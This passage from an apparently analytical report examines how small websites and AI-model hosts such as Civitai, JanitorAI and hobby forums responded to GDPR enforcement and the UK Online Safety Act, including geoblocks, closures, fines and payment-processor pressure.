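Clearview mounted a legal challenge only in Britain. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data-protection regulator, fined it £7.5 million in May 2022 and issued an enforcement notice. In October 2023 the First-tier Tribunal decided that the ICO had no jurisdiction. According to 11KBW's *Upper Tribunal hands down Clearview v ICO judgment*, the tribunal held that Clearview's activities were within the law's territorial reach but outside the subject matter it covers. Clearview's customers were foreign law-enforcement and government agencies.

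The Upper Tribunal reversed that decision in October 2025. According to the ICO's summary, *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025), the tribunal found that Clearview's processing is related to monitoring the behaviour of UK residents, and that selling to foreign governments does not exempt a private company from the law. The judges sent the case back to the lower tribunal to decide the rest of Clearview's appeal.

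Clearview then took the case to the Court of Appeal, which heard it from 19 to 21 October 2026. The judges must decide whether Clearview itself monitors people, whether its work relates to monitoring by its customers, and whether serving foreign states exempts it. *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) takes these questions from the written argument of Privacy International, a charity supporting the ICO. By early December, more than four years after the fine, news reports had not mentioned a judgment on whether the ICO was entitled to impose it.

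A geoblock would not have solved Clearview's problem, because the law applies to it on the basis of the people in its database, wherever its customers are. Clearview told the court that an order to delete data could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). A developer who trained a model on photos or posts from the open web is partly in the same position, because blocking British visitors leaves the training data unchanged. It is much less clear that such a developer monitors anyone, because Clearview sells a tool for finding particular people, whereas most image generators and language models serve other purposes.

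Regulators also find it hard to collect fines inside the EU. Ireland's authority, which supervises many of the largest technology companies because their European headquarters are there, has imposed about €4.5 billion in fines and received barely €20 million, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026). An Irish court must confirm a fine before it becomes payable, and that can take years. But unlike companies with no assets in the EU, Google and Meta have Irish subsidiaries with money in them, so they will have to pay if they lose in court.

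### Locatefamily.com

Locatefamily.com, a free website for finding lost relatives and old friends, looks more like something a small host might run than Clearview, which has police contracts and a team of barristers. The site published names, addresses and telephone numbers, including those of about 700,000 people in the Netherlands, many of whom had never registered and did not know they were listed. People in several countries complained that they could not get their details removed. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2021), the Dutch regulator investigated with nine other European authorities and Canada's privacy commissioner.

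The site's operator replied that it was not in the EU, had no representative there and did not offer goods or services to the EU. The regulator disagreed, and in December 2020 it fined the operator €525,000 for having no representative. It also demanded that the operator appoint one or pay €20,000 for every two weeks of delay, up to €120,000. WSGR Data Advisor (2021), a law firm's blog, notes that the regulator did not specify in its decision why it thought the site was offering services in the EU.

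That omission should worry small hosts more than the size of the fine. A free repository in Ohio that never advertised in Europe would make the same argument as Locatefamily.com and expect the targeting test to protect it. The Dutch regulator rejected that argument without explaining how a foreign provider can tell whether the GDPR applies to it. Locatefamily.com might have done better in court, where the preamble's remarks about accessibility would have helped, but it would have had to hire Dutch lawyers to bring the case.

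Ignoring the fine was probably cheaper for the operator. The regulator never established where the operator was, though technical traces suggested it was in Canada. WSGR Data Advisor expected that the regulator might have trouble with jurisdiction if the operator refused to pay. The Dutch magazine Computable reported that it was unclear whether the site had appointed a representative when the regulator announced the fine in May 2021. There is no public sign that the operator paid.

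This was the first time a regulator had enforced the duty to appoint a representative. DataRep's *LocateFamily.com fined €525,000* says that earlier enforcement against companies outside the EU had fallen almost entirely on "major players". DataRep sells representative services and would benefit if small sites felt threatened, so its admission that regulators had mostly left them alone is fairly credible.

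### Italy's orders against AI services

Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, has acted directly against foreign AI services. In February 2023 it ordered Luka, the Californian company behind the companion chatbot Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data, mainly because of risks to children. Luka suspended the service in Italy and later added an age check. In 2025 the Garante fined the company €5 million and found the age check inadequate.

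DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, responded differently. In January 2025 the Garante asked what personal data its chatbot collected and where it stored that data. The companies behind the chatbot answered that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The Garante then ordered them to stop processing Italians' data. By then the app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores, but people could reportedly still open the website.

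The order concerned the chatbot, which sends users' messages to DeepSeek's servers. DeepSeek's weights stayed on Hugging Face, and people in Italy could still download them and run the model without giving DeepSeek any personal data. A host that runs models for other people therefore faces considerably more data protection risk than one that only distributes files. A small host worried about the GDPR could keep its downloads open to Europe and block only its chat page there. That would remove the part of the service that collects new data from Europeans, although the model may still contain personal data memorised from its training.

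### Fear and actual enforcement

On this record, small foreign providers have had little to fear from GDPR fines. By April 2022 European authorities had issued 1,054 fines worth more than €1.6 billion, according to the tracker that Janßen and colleagues cite. The clearest case of a fine against an obscure foreign site is Locatefamily.com, and even there the regulator could not find the operator. In the decision rule, the probability of a penalty and the amount collectable were both close to zero for a provider with no European assets, so ignoring the law is the cheapest response.

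The record may understate the risk, however. A regulator cannot fine a site for serving Europeans if the site has already blocked them, so some of the providers most likely to be fined are missing from the record. Others may have quietly complied after receiving a letter. Blocking also does not guarantee that a regulator will leave a site alone. The ICO continued its case against Imgur, an image-sharing site, after the site had blocked British visitors.

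Blocking was also rational in 2018, when nobody knew how regulators would behave and a block cost almost nothing. European readers earned the news chains so little that even a slight fear of a fine would have justified giving them up. Larger AI developers have since made a related calculation with far more at stake. Meta, for example, has cited data-protection law as a reason for delaying models in Europe.

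A lone developer who hosts models under their own name has a further reason for caution, because they would owe any fine personally, whereas a newspaper chain's executives could expect the company to pay. An unpaid European penalty could still matter years later if the developer takes a job in Berlin or sells the project to a firm with European customers.

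## The UK Online Safety Act and the hobby forums that closed, blocked or stayed

The hobby forums that had to respond to Britain's Online Safety Act in early 2025 resemble small model hosts more closely than the newspaper chains that blocked European readers in 2018. One or two volunteers typically ran each forum, with no lawyer and little income. The forums also often had more to lose than the chains, which lost almost nothing by blocking Europe. The Act's first safety duties took effect on 17 March 2025. In the months before, some forums announced that they would close and others that they would block British visitors, and several later changed their minds.

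### Which services the Act covers

The *Online Safety Act 2023* mainly regulates "user-to-user" services, where one user can come across content that another has created, uploaded or shared. The proportion of such content on a site does not matter, and a site can qualify before anyone has shared anything if it has a function for doing so. The definition therefore covers forums, games with a chat box and wikis with private messages.

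The service must also have links with the UK. One of the three tests for this is having a "significant number" of British users, which operators have struggled to interpret. In the thread *Georestriction of the UK* on the forum of Haiku, a volunteer-built operating system, a member pointed out that if one of a site's ten users were British, that would be a significant share of its membership but not a significant number.

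A repository of AI models is a user-to-user service if people other than its operator can upload models, pictures or comments that visitors then see. Pictures and comments plainly count as content, so it hardly matters whether weights do. A developer who publishes only their own models on their own site is outside the definition. That developer can probably also let visitors comment, because the Act exempts services whose users can only comment on the provider's own content. Adding a gallery where users post images they have made with the model would bring the site within the Act.

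A service that runs a model and returns the results privately may be outside the Act too. *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties, criminal liability* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Osborne Clarke, reports that Ofcom, the regulator, treats a chatbot as outside the Act if users can interact only with the chatbot, it does not search several websites or databases to answer them, and it does not generate pornography. In April 2026 Parliament gave ministers the power to extend the Act to AI services like these.

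### What a small service has to do

The *Online Safety Act 2023* imposes a core set of duties on every user-to-user service, whatever its size. The provider must assess how likely users are to encounter illegal content, considering each kind of "priority" illegal content, such as terrorist material, separately. The provider must record the assessment, keep it up to date, and do another before making any significant change to the site's design or operation. The provider must also take down illegal content swiftly after learning of it, explain in the terms of service how the site protects users, and let people report content and complain.

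The provider must then decide whether children are likely to use the service. If they are, it must carry out a second risk assessment and take measures to protect them. If not, it must reassess whether children are likely to use the service within a year, according to Ofcom's *Protection of children duties under the Online Safety Act*. Fewer services need age checks than many forum owners feared. "Highly effective" checks are compulsory for user-to-user services that allow pornography and that children are likely to access, according to *UK Online Safety Act 2023*, a timeline by the law firm Reed Smith. A forum that bans pornography can usually do without them.

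The safety measures depend on the provider's "size and capacity" and on the risks it has found. The Act does not qualify the duty to assess those risks in the same way, and every provider's assessment must be "suitable and sufficient". If a service has good reason to rate itself low-risk, Ofcom expects only basic measures, which it lists in Ofcom's *Helping small services navigate the Online Safety Act*:

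- clear terms and conditions
- a complaints tool, with a process for dealing with complaints
- the ability to review content and remove it quickly
- a named person responsible for compliance

Small services also do not pay the fees that fund Ofcom's work. Westminster Brief's *Draft Online Safety Act 2023 (Qualifying Worldwide Revenue) Regulations 2025* (2025) reports that Ofcom recommended charging only providers with at least £250 million in qualifying revenue. The Act's duties cover only how a service operates in the UK and affects UK users, so a foreign host can comply for those users and leave the site unchanged for everyone else.

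For a small site, most of the work of complying is reading and paperwork. Gilbert (2025), in *Should the government repeal the Online Safety Act?*, worked through Ofcom's process as if he ran a forum. The links led him in circles, and he faced 84 pages of guidance on risk assessment and a 33-page form for recording the results. He thought critics had exaggerated the Act's faults, but he sympathised with volunteers who gave up. A user who drafted a risk assessment for Online Go Server, a site for playing the board game Go, called the task "not impossible but pretty daunting" in *UK users will soon be unable to access the forums or chat*. The user expected the Act to require few changes to the site itself.

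IFTAS's *What Fediverse Service Providers Need to Know* (2025), a guide for people who run small social-media servers, calls compliance "achievable and proportionate" for most community services. This is compatible with the complaints, because thirty hours of reading may be proportionate to the harm Parliament wanted to prevent and still be more than a volunteer will spend on a site that earns nothing.

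### The maximum fine

Ofcom can fine a provider up to £18 million or 10 percent of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. SCL's *Ofcom publishes approach for setting fees and maximum penalties* (2025) explains that qualifying revenue means worldwide revenue from the relevant parts of regulated services, and not everything the company earns. The effect of the cap is very different for companies of different sizes:

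| Qualifying worldwide revenue | 10 percent of revenue | Maximum fine | Maximum as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| £1 million | £100,000 | £18 million | 1,800% |
| £180 million | £18 million | £18 million | 10% |
| £1 billion | £100 million | £100 million | 10% |

Every provider with annual revenue below £180 million faces the same maximum fine of £18 million, including a hobbyist with no revenue. A firm with £1 million in annual revenue could in theory owe eighteen years' revenue, compared with about five weeks' revenue for a firm with £1 billion.

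In practice Ofcom could not fine a small site anywhere near the maximum for a minor failure. Schedule 13 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* requires a penalty to be appropriate and proportionate to the failure, and Ofcom must take account of any steps the provider has taken to comply. Ofcom fined two pornography companies well below the cap for breaking the rules on age checks. Reed Smith records that First Time Videos was fined £80,000 and Xgroovy £700,000, and that Xgroovy was fined another £30,000 for not answering an information request on time. Xgroovy's total is about 4 percent of £18 million. Whether Ofcom can collect fines from companies abroad is a separate question, which the message board 4chan has since tested.

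### When managers can go to prison

Many announcements also mentioned prison, although failing to write a risk assessment is not a crime. *How to Comply with the UK's Online Safety Act*, a ready-made notice for sites that want to block Britain, tells visitors that operators must work through hundreds of pages of documents or face "£18,000,000 fines, even imprisonment". The Act does not introduce "wholesale criminal liability" for directors, according to *Criminal Liability for Senior Managers under the Online Safety Act* (2023), a summary by the law firm RPC.

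A manager can become liable when Ofcom requests information from a company, because Ofcom can require the company to name a senior manager in its reply. Under section 110 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*, the named manager commits an offence if the company fails to comply with the request, gives false information, sends encrypted information that Ofcom cannot read or destroys information, and the manager did not take all reasonable steps to prevent this. Managers who did not know that the company had named them have a defence. Global Partners Digital (2023), a digital-rights organisation, wrote that under the bill, before it became law, a manager could only be fined for a failure to answer but could be imprisoned for up to two years over false, unreadable or destroyed information.

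Section 138 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* also makes it a crime to disobey certain requirements of a final order from Ofcom, called a confirmation decision, without a reasonable excuse. The offence covers requirements about child sexual abuse material and specified duties to protect children, and the maximum sentence is two years. Before making a confirmation decision, Ofcom must investigate and issue a provisional notice, which the provider can contest. The provider can also appeal against the final decision. According to Kingsley Napley (2026), the Crime and Policing Act 2026 created a similar offence for executives who ignore an Ofcom order to remove intimate images shared without consent.

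Section 202 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* makes a company's officers guilty of its offences if they consented to them, connived at them or allowed them through neglect. The section applies only if the company has committed an offence. A similar rule for unincorporated groups covers volunteers who run a forum together without forming a company.

Someone who runs a site alone is more exposed than an employed manager because they are the provider and receive Ofcom's notices directly. But they commit none of these offences until Ofcom has written to them and they have refused to comply, lied or destroyed information.

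The Crime and Policing Act also created offences that do not depend on an Ofcom order. Osborne Clarke explain that the Act makes it a crime to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply an image generator designed for child sexual abuse images or fake intimate images of a person. Both individuals and companies can commit these offences. They probably matter more to someone who hosts image models than any of the Online Safety Act's own criminal provisions, because some uploaders fine-tune models for these purposes.

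### British forums

The London cycling forum LFGSS was the first whose closure attracted wide attention. On 16 December 2024 its operator announced that the forum would shut down the day before the Act took effect because compliance was effectively impossible, according to Techdirt's *Death Of A Forum*. The operator also planned to delete the roughly 300 smaller communities they ran on the same servers, according to the notice quoted in *Is this the first casualty of the Online Safety Act?*.

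The Hamster Forum, which had about 850 members, gave two days' notice in March 2025 that it would close. Its owner explained the decision to other forum owners in *UK Online Safety Regulations and impact on Forums*, a thread on a software company's support site. Children read the forum, and the owner could not guarantee catching an inappropriate post from a spammer or an angry member in time.

The forum reopened in May with 45 of its former members. The owner had deleted everyone's private messages, switched off messaging between members and installed software that uses AI to moderate posts. The owner reports that the software works well, although it sometimes misclassifies remarks about a pet's cage as child cruelty. A year after the closure, the forum had 622 members, about a quarter fewer than before. An old Reddit post saying that the forum had closed still ranked high in Google's results.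 The owner had closed a second forum at the same time as the first and never reopened it. Its members moved to Discord, a large American chat service, which the owner thought was "not the same".

Other British sites stayed open, though some closed the parts that worried them. The community site for Charlbury, a small town in Oxfordshire, closed its debate board. *Hamster forum and local residents' websites shut down by new internet laws* (Attenborough, 2025) quotes the site's administrator, Richard Fairhurst, predicting that the Act would push people from small British sites "towards the American giants". The forum for BBC BASIC, a programming language, stayed open while its operators worked on compliance. Rambling Readers, a books forum, completed and published its risk assessment.

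### Foreign sites

Lobsters, an American forum for programmers with about 2,500 active users a day, announced in January 2025 that it would block users in Britain from 16 March. Its administrator, Peter Bhat Harkins, could not afford legal advice. He also objected in principle to a British law governing a site run from the United States, and thought that complying would encourage other countries to write similar laws. But he did not want to lose his British users, and asked them to help him find a reason not to block them. He would have accepted an assurance from Ofcom, or a British lawyer's opinion, that the Act did not apply.

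The operator of Lobsters cancelled the block on Britain in March after concluding that the risk to the site was low. In the statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, he still held that a hobby site could not comply with a 250-page law and more than 3,000 pages of guidance, but he would now block Britain only if Ofcom threatened the site directly.

Harkins had lowered his estimate of p, the probability of a penalty in the decision rule. He had also found that a host can wait, an option the rule leaves out. A geoblock takes very little time to switch on, and Ofcom usually contacts a provider before taking formal action, so a foreign host can keep its British users for now and block them when the first letter arrives. Waiting is riskier if the host would owe a penalty for the period before the block.

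Haiku's board announced a block on British users of its forum in January 2025, after discussing it for more than ten days. It worried about having to repeat the assessments and about risking money that supporters had donated for software development. The board member who posted the notice said he would not have minded a one-off assessment. British users protested, and one said he might stop his monthly donation. Another noted that the forum's privacy policy dated from 2013, before the GDPR, and that Haiku had never blocked the EU. A British volunteer offered to do the assessments. After 112 replies, the board closed the thread and said it would try to work out an arrangement with him that kept the forum available in Britain.

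Other foreign sites did block British users. Lemmy.zip, a discussion site hosted in Finland with about 260 daily users, blocked Britain in February 2025 and compared the Act to China's "great firewall". Repo.or.cz, a public code host, did the same on 29 July. Online Go Server planned to block British users from its forums and chat only. An American forum owner, posting in the same thread as the Hamster Forum's owner, had blocked Britain, the whole EU and many other countries because dealing with their laws was "just not worth the trouble".

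Unredacted, which runs free privacy and anti-censorship services, neither complied with the Act nor blocked UK users. In *The UK Online Safety Act & age verification* (2026), the organisation refuses to verify ages on its chat servers and advises people against registering with matrix.org, a larger chat server, because matrix.org is based in Britain and subject to the Act. The law's reach abroad may have given Unredacted a way to attract users, since it could ignore a rule that its British competitor had to follow.

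The table compares what some of these sites announced with the latest known outcome.

| Site | Base | Announcement | Latest known outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFGSS | UK | Closure | Back online by September 2025 |
| Hamster Forum | UK | Closure | Reopened after two months |
| HEXUS forums | UK | Closure | Reported closed in March 2025 |
| Charlbury | UK | Closure of one board | Rest of the site stayed open |
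| Lobsters | US | Geoblock | Cancelled |
| Haiku | US | Geoblock | Board sought a way to avoid it |
| lemmy.zip | Finland | Geoblock | Took effect in February 2025 |
| repo.or.cz | Outside the UK | Geoblock | Took effect in July 2025 |

The British sites announced closures, while the foreign ones announced geoblocks. A geoblock is of little use to a forum whose members mostly live in Britain, and it would not protect an owner who also lives there. A model host based abroad is in the same position as Lobsters or Haiku, so the British closures are weak evidence of whether it would shut down. They are more relevant to a British model host, which would have to comply, drop some functions or close.

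### The lists of closures as evidence

Most of what is known about these sites comes from lists compiled by volunteers and campaigners. Archive Team, a group that preserves websites before they disappear, published *UK Online Safety Act 2023*, which gives dates and links to the announcements. *Online Safety Act - shutdowns and site blocks* relies on user reports and comes from the Open Rights Group, a British campaign group that wanted ministers to exempt small, harmless sites. The technology lawyer Neil Brown kept a third list, which is the source of Gilbert's count of 22 forums that had shut down by September 2025.

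Reversals are easy to miss. In November 2025 the Open Rights Group's list still showed Lobsters, LFGSS and the Hamster Forum as shutting down, although LFGSS and the Hamster Forum had reopened and Lobsters had only ever planned a geoblock. Archive Team noted that the Hamster Forum had returned, but not that Lobsters had changed its plan. Archive Team also found recent posts on Ready To Go, a forum for Sunderland football supporters, after its owner had announced that it would soon close.

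The lists are also bound to omit some real withdrawals, because a site with forty members can close without anyone reporting it, and a foreign site can block British users without announcing it. The reasons given for closing or blocking come from the owners, and an owner who was already tired of running a forum could easily blame the law.

Nobody has counted the sites that stayed. Ofcom estimates that the Act covers more than 100,000 services, so Brown's 22 closures would be about one in 4,500. This is not a reliable closure rate, because the 100,000 includes many services that are not forums and the 22 excludes geoblocks. But even twenty times as many closures would be less than half a percent of the services covered. In Ofcom's survey of 125 services, 67 percent had completed an illegal-content risk assessment, but Ofcom warns that the sample is not representative, so the survey is weak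 evidence about hobby sites.

### Ofcom's reply

In response to the closures, Ofcom acknowledged that some small services felt they might have to shut down, but told them this was "unlikely to be the case". A spokesman told the Telegraph in March 2025 that the regulator did not want to punish small, low-risk sites that were "trying to comply in good faith", as Attenborough reported. Ofcom would begin with services that posed particular risks because of their size or the kind of material they carried.

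Ofcom also produced a *Regulation checker*, which takes about ten minutes and indicates whether the Act applies, although Ofcom warns that the result is not legal advice. Providers can then use its digital toolkit to work through the assessments step by step. Some other help, such as answers to questions that small services asked at meetings in spring 2025, came too late for forums that had closed in March.

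Ofcom's enforcement so far fits what it promised. By October 2025 it had opened 21 investigations into the providers of 69 sites and apps (Ofcom, 2025). The cases Reed Smith lists for September and October 2026 concern pornography sites, the sharing of intimate images and a file-sharing service at risk of carrying child abuse images. Gilbert considers the chance of action against the Hamster Forum "vanishingly small" unless someone uses it to cause harm.

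The reassurance is weaker for a site in Lobsters' position, because it covers services that are trying to comply. The law firm Bristows, in *My organisation runs a small online forum*, expects Ofcom to be more lenient with organisations that have made an effort, and notes that no service is exempt for being small. Lobsters has to rely on being foreign and a low priority. Ofcom also never intended to overlook small sites in general. Before the duties began, its chief executive told the government that the smallest services can pose "a significant risk to UK citizens", especially those that host the most harmful content (Dawes, 2024).

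### AI sites that cannot call themselves low-risk

Ofcom treats low-risk services more lightly, but many AI sites cannot justify the low-risk rating that a hamster forum can. If users of an image-model community post sexual pictures, the site needs age checks, and people may also use the site to share intimate images of real people. Since 30 September 2026, Ofcom has expected certain higher-risk services to compare uploads with databases of known intimate images. The Crime and Policing Act adds a duty to remove reported intimate images within 48 hours. These measures require far more than a few days of paperwork, so such a site has a stronger reason to leave Britain than the forums had.

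JanitorAI, where people chat with AI characters, blocked British internet addresses in 2025. JanitorAI's *FAQ* (2025) attributes the block to the site's lack of age checks. Civitai, a model-sharing site, also blocked Britain. A repository that carries only language models and discussion is more like Haiku's forum or repo.or.cz than either of these sites, and could probably rate itself low-risk.

An image-model site could drop its riskiest functions, as the forums that switched off private messages did. Closing its gallery and comments but keeping the downloads would remove most of the pictures that make age checks necessary. The site would still be a user-to-user service as long as outsiders could upload models, and it would have to consider what those models were made to produce.

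## Civitai: a model-sharing site that blocked the United Kingdom

Civitai, an American site where people share image-generating models, blocked all visitors from the United Kingdom in July 2025. This is probably the clearest case of a model host refusing a whole country's users because of that country's law. Civitai explained its decision at greater length than most of the forum owners did, so outsiders can check its reasons against the Online Safety Act. That year it also changed its content rules several times under pressure from payment companies, and those changes applied worldwide.

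### The site and its record

Civitai began in 2022. By November 2024 it had about 3 million registered users and 12 to 13 million visitors a month, according to *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026). It had raised more than $5 million, some of it from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Civitai was far larger than Lobsters or the Hamster Forum, but it said it could not afford the lawyers it needed.

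Many of the uploads are LoRAs, small add-on files that let a larger image model produce something new, such as a drawing style or a person's face. Users can download them and run them at home, or pay Civitai to generate images on its servers. They pay in Buzz, a virtual currency that costs a dollar per 1,000. They can also post their pictures, comment on other people's, and offer a "bounty" in Buzz to whoever makes the model or image they want.

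*Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) examined 221,304 files on Civitai and found that 33,804 of them, about 15 percent, were flagged as made to reproduce a real person's likeness. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) searched the site for models labelled "Celebrity" and found a similar number, though some depicted people who were not celebrities. One user had uploaded 975 of these models, while almost half of the uploaders had shared only one. Users added nearly 2,400 in December 2024 alone.

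Civitai's rules prohibited non-consensual pornography, but Gorwa and Veale pointed out in 2023 that the site made it easy to produce by combining a model of a real person with other models. The bounties show some of the demand. Of the 4,847 requests that Ghosh and colleagues collected from late 2023 to January 2025, 323 asked for a real person, most often a famous woman. Only 24 of these came with example pictures that Civitai had rated as adult, so a moderator relying on the ratings would have missed most of them.

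Civitai had lost a supplier over this kind of material before any regulator was involved. OctoML, which provided computing power for Civitai's image generator, ended the relationship after a series of press investigations, according to 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse*. Civitai responded by blocking prompts that combined certain celebrities' names with sexual terms, but the reporters found that the filter missed other celebrities.

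### The reasons Civitai gave

Platforms that host pornography had until 25 July 2025 to introduce "highly effective" age checks for British users (Antoniou, 2025, *Implementation of age verification requirements under the Online Safety Act 2023*). Civitai set its block for 11:59 p.m. UTC on 24 July, which was 12:59 a.m. on 25 July in Britain. Shakes Fist copied the full announcement into a post on the technology site Slashdot, *Civitai Blocking Access to the United Kingdom*.

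Civitai told its users that the Act applied as soon as anyone in Britain could open the site. The Act's test is narrower, but Civitai would almost certainly have met it by having a significant number of British users. If only one visitor in fifty was British, the site had about 250,000 British visitors a month.

Civitai's list of duties was mostly accurate. A site like Civitai does need risk assessments, ongoing paperwork, age checks and more moderation. But Civitai was wrong that the age checks had to be biometric, because Ofcom also accepts other methods, such as credit-card checks. Civitai also objected to removing "new categories of content" under Britain's law on extreme pornography. The category was new to Civitai's moderators, but possessing such material has been a crime in England since 2009.

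Civitai said the law was over 250 pages long and Ofcom's guidance over 3,000. The operator of Lobsters had given the same figures in March, in the statement that Willison reproduced, and had also complained of cross-referenced "legalese". Civitai may have picked up the argument from forum owners, although Lobsters had cancelled its own block by then.

Civitai estimated that compliance would take hundreds of hours and tens of thousands of dollars in legal fees, and said it would also need a full-time legal team and more moderators. It gave no breakdown, but its estimate of hours and fees is believable for a site with this much sexual content. The permanent staff would cost far more than the initial legal advice, so the case for leaving the UK depends largely on whether Civitai needed them.

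The maximum fine Civitai quoted was close enough to the statutory figure, but its example was misleading. Civitai said Ofcom was already fining platforms, and cited a £1.05 million fine against OnlyFans, a subscription site known for pornography. Ofcom did impose that fine on 27 March 2025, ten days after the first duties under the Online Safety Act took effect. But according to Antoniou, the investigation had begun in May 2024 under video-sharing rules that Parliament had added to the Communications Act 2003. *Online Safety* (2025), a note by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, also places the fine under "a predecessor regime". The older rules covered only video services established in the UK, so Ofcom could not have used them against Civitai.

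OnlyFans's owner had also committed a different breach from the one Civitai feared, by twice giving Ofcom inaccurate information about its age checks. A small foreign host that answered Ofcom's questions truthfully would not have risked that penalty. Ofcom's £20,000 fine against 4chan, announced in October 2025, would have been a better example, but Civitai had already blocked the United Kingdom by then.

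Civitai also exaggerated the personal risk. It said directors and designated managers could face criminal liability if Ofcom found that the company had failed in its child-safety or moderation duties. Such a failure is not itself a crime; the offences concern how a company responds to Ofcom's formal demands. The notice that British visitors saw was vaguer, listing "personal liability for staff" among the Act's requirements, according to *Civitai, a popular platform for hosting AI-generated images and a model repository*, a thread on a privacy forum.

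Civitai was partly right that Ofcom's first contact could be a formal breach notice, but such a notice is provisional and the company can contest it.

The last reason, specific to Civitai, was that it could not hope to go unnoticed. It said it had met the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, several times to defend its AI-generated content. Civitai is the only source for these meetings, but the claim is plausible because the Home Office was then taking a bill through Parliament that included offences aimed at AI image tools. The Home Office does not enforce the Online Safety Act, but a company that had already discussed its content with officials there could reasonably expect Ofcom, which does, to know about it. Civitai therefore had good reason to expect a letter from Ofcom, while Lobsters could keep its British users and wait to see whether it received one.

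### What Britain was worth to Civitai

Civitai has not published its British revenue, but its figures for Buzz sales allow a rough guess. In April 2025, 29,500 users bought Buzz. If 5 percent of them were British and each spent $10 a month, Civitai earned about $177,000 a year from Britain, before server costs. In September, two months after the block, Civitai had 13,800 buyers worldwide. On the same assumptions, British sales would then have been worth about $83,000 a year.

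Both assumptions are guesses, but they suggest that whether Civitai could have made money in Britain depends on which of its cost estimates is right. It could have paid tens of thousands of dollars once and still made a profit there within a year or two. A full-time lawyer and extra moderators would probably have cost more each year than Britain brought in. Age checks would have added to the cost, because vendors typically charge for each check and most visitors to a free site never pay anything.

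Civitai's sales collapsed because it lost its card processor in May, which had nothing to do with Britain. The British market was therefore worth much less to it in July, when it was deciding whether to stay, than it had been in the spring.

### Payment companies and the ban on real people

In January 2025, payment processors told Civitai to remove all sexual content or lose the ability to take payments, according to Civitai (2025). Civitai tried to satisfy them by banning depictions of incest, self-harm and several fetishes, and by stopping creators from earning money on content showing real people, as 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reported. These changes did not satisfy the processors, and Civitai stopped taking card payments on 23 May, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*. Users could no longer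 buy Buzz or start memberships by card.

The day before, Civitai had announced that it would remove every model and image of a real person. The ban covered both public figures and private individuals, even in innocent pictures. It also covered fan art of Indiana Jones, because the character looks like Harrison Ford. Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) calls the change "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners" and says it had to be complete within the week.

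Civitai also cited two laws. The American Take It Down Act, signed that week, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including AI-made ones, and requires platforms to remove them on request. The EU's AI Act mainly requires people who publish deepfakes to disclose that they are artificial, and that requirement would not take effect for more than a year. Neither law required a site to delete a clothed portrait of an actor. The laws may have convinced Civitai that stricter rules were coming, but the payment companies determined how broad the ban was and how quickly it happened.

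Civitai also had to comply with the terms of other suppliers. On 29 July, five days after the British block, it announced that it was removing Stability AI's core models from its image generator. Stability AI, which developed Stable Diffusion, had just prohibited sexually explicit uses of its models (Civitai, *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change*, 2025).

The table sets the British block beside these other changes.

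| Date | Source of pressure | What Civitai did | Who lost access |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Payment companies, with new laws in the background | Removed models and images of real people | Everyone |
| July 2025 | Online Safety Act | Geoblock | Visitors from the UK |
| July 2025 | Stability AI's new policy | Took its core models out of the image generator | Everyone using the generator |
| October 2025 | Payment companies | Stopped users spending free Buzz on sexual images | Everyone using free Buzz |

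The difference comes mostly from what Civitai had to give up to escape each demand. RPC's *Ofcom fines 4chan for breaches of Online Safety Act* (2026) notes that the Act does not restrict what users outside the UK see. Civitai could therefore try to avoid it by giving up one country. A card processor objects to what a merchant sells, wherever the buyer lives, so blocking one country would not have helped. Civitai would have had to give up card payments worldwide, and when it went without them for a few months, it lost more than half its buyers.

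Civitai is an American company, so it could not avoid the Take It Down Act by blocking a country, the way it had blocked the United Kingdom. The British forums were in the same position under the Online Safety Act.

The May ban also casts doubt on Civitai's claim that it could not comply in Britain. Civitai promised to remove tens of thousands of models within days when its whole income was at risk. This was a different task from writing risk assessments or checking ages, but it shows that Civitai could moderate on a large scale given enough reason. It more likely decided that British users were not worth the expense.

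Payment companies are powerful enforcers because they don't need jurisdiction over the host. They act under a contract, so they can penalize a host immediately, without the notices and appeals that Ofcom must allow. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* describes the same pressure on Tensor.Art, a rival site, which "temporarily" restricted models for pornography and celebrity likenesses. There is no sign that the processors were acting for a British or European regulator. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that they made their demands because they did not want to be associated with this type of material. But a government that cannot collect a fine from a foreign host could try to put similar pressure on the companies that process the host's payments.

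### Splitting the site

Civitai eventually found a way to satisfy the payment processors without giving up sexual content. In August 2025 it launched Civitai Green, a version without adult material. In October it made Green a separate platform where users could pay by card. According to TechTactician's *6 Sites Like Civitai*, civitai.com became the safe-for-work site in April 2026 and all mature content moved to civitai.red, largely because of payment processors.

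After the split, Civitai could reopen civitai.com in Britain and keep civitai.red blocked, an option it did not have in July 2025. Without pornography, civitai.com could probably avoid the age checks, which were among the most expensive duties on Civitai's list. Civitai would still have to write the risk assessments and moderate uploads, and Ofcom might not accept a low-risk rating from a site that hosts models capable of producing sexual images once downloaded.

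Civitai has also described a more ambitious plan for thousands of communities to run their own versions of the site with their own rules. Its aim is that no payment processor or government can shut down "creative AI". Each operator would be responsible for its own service, and most would have even less money for lawyers than Civitai. Regulators would find them harder to pursue, but many more small hosts would have to decide how to respond to British law.

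### JanitorAI

The character-chat site JanitorAI announced that it would block access from the UK starting the same day as Civitai. According to airhangerf15's summary in *JanitorAI Blocks UK Access Due to UK's Online Safety Act*, the site had misunderstood the Act and found late that its requirements were stricter than expected. "I completely botched understanding what this thing actually requires," the site wrote in its announcement, adding that the Act involved more than content moderation.

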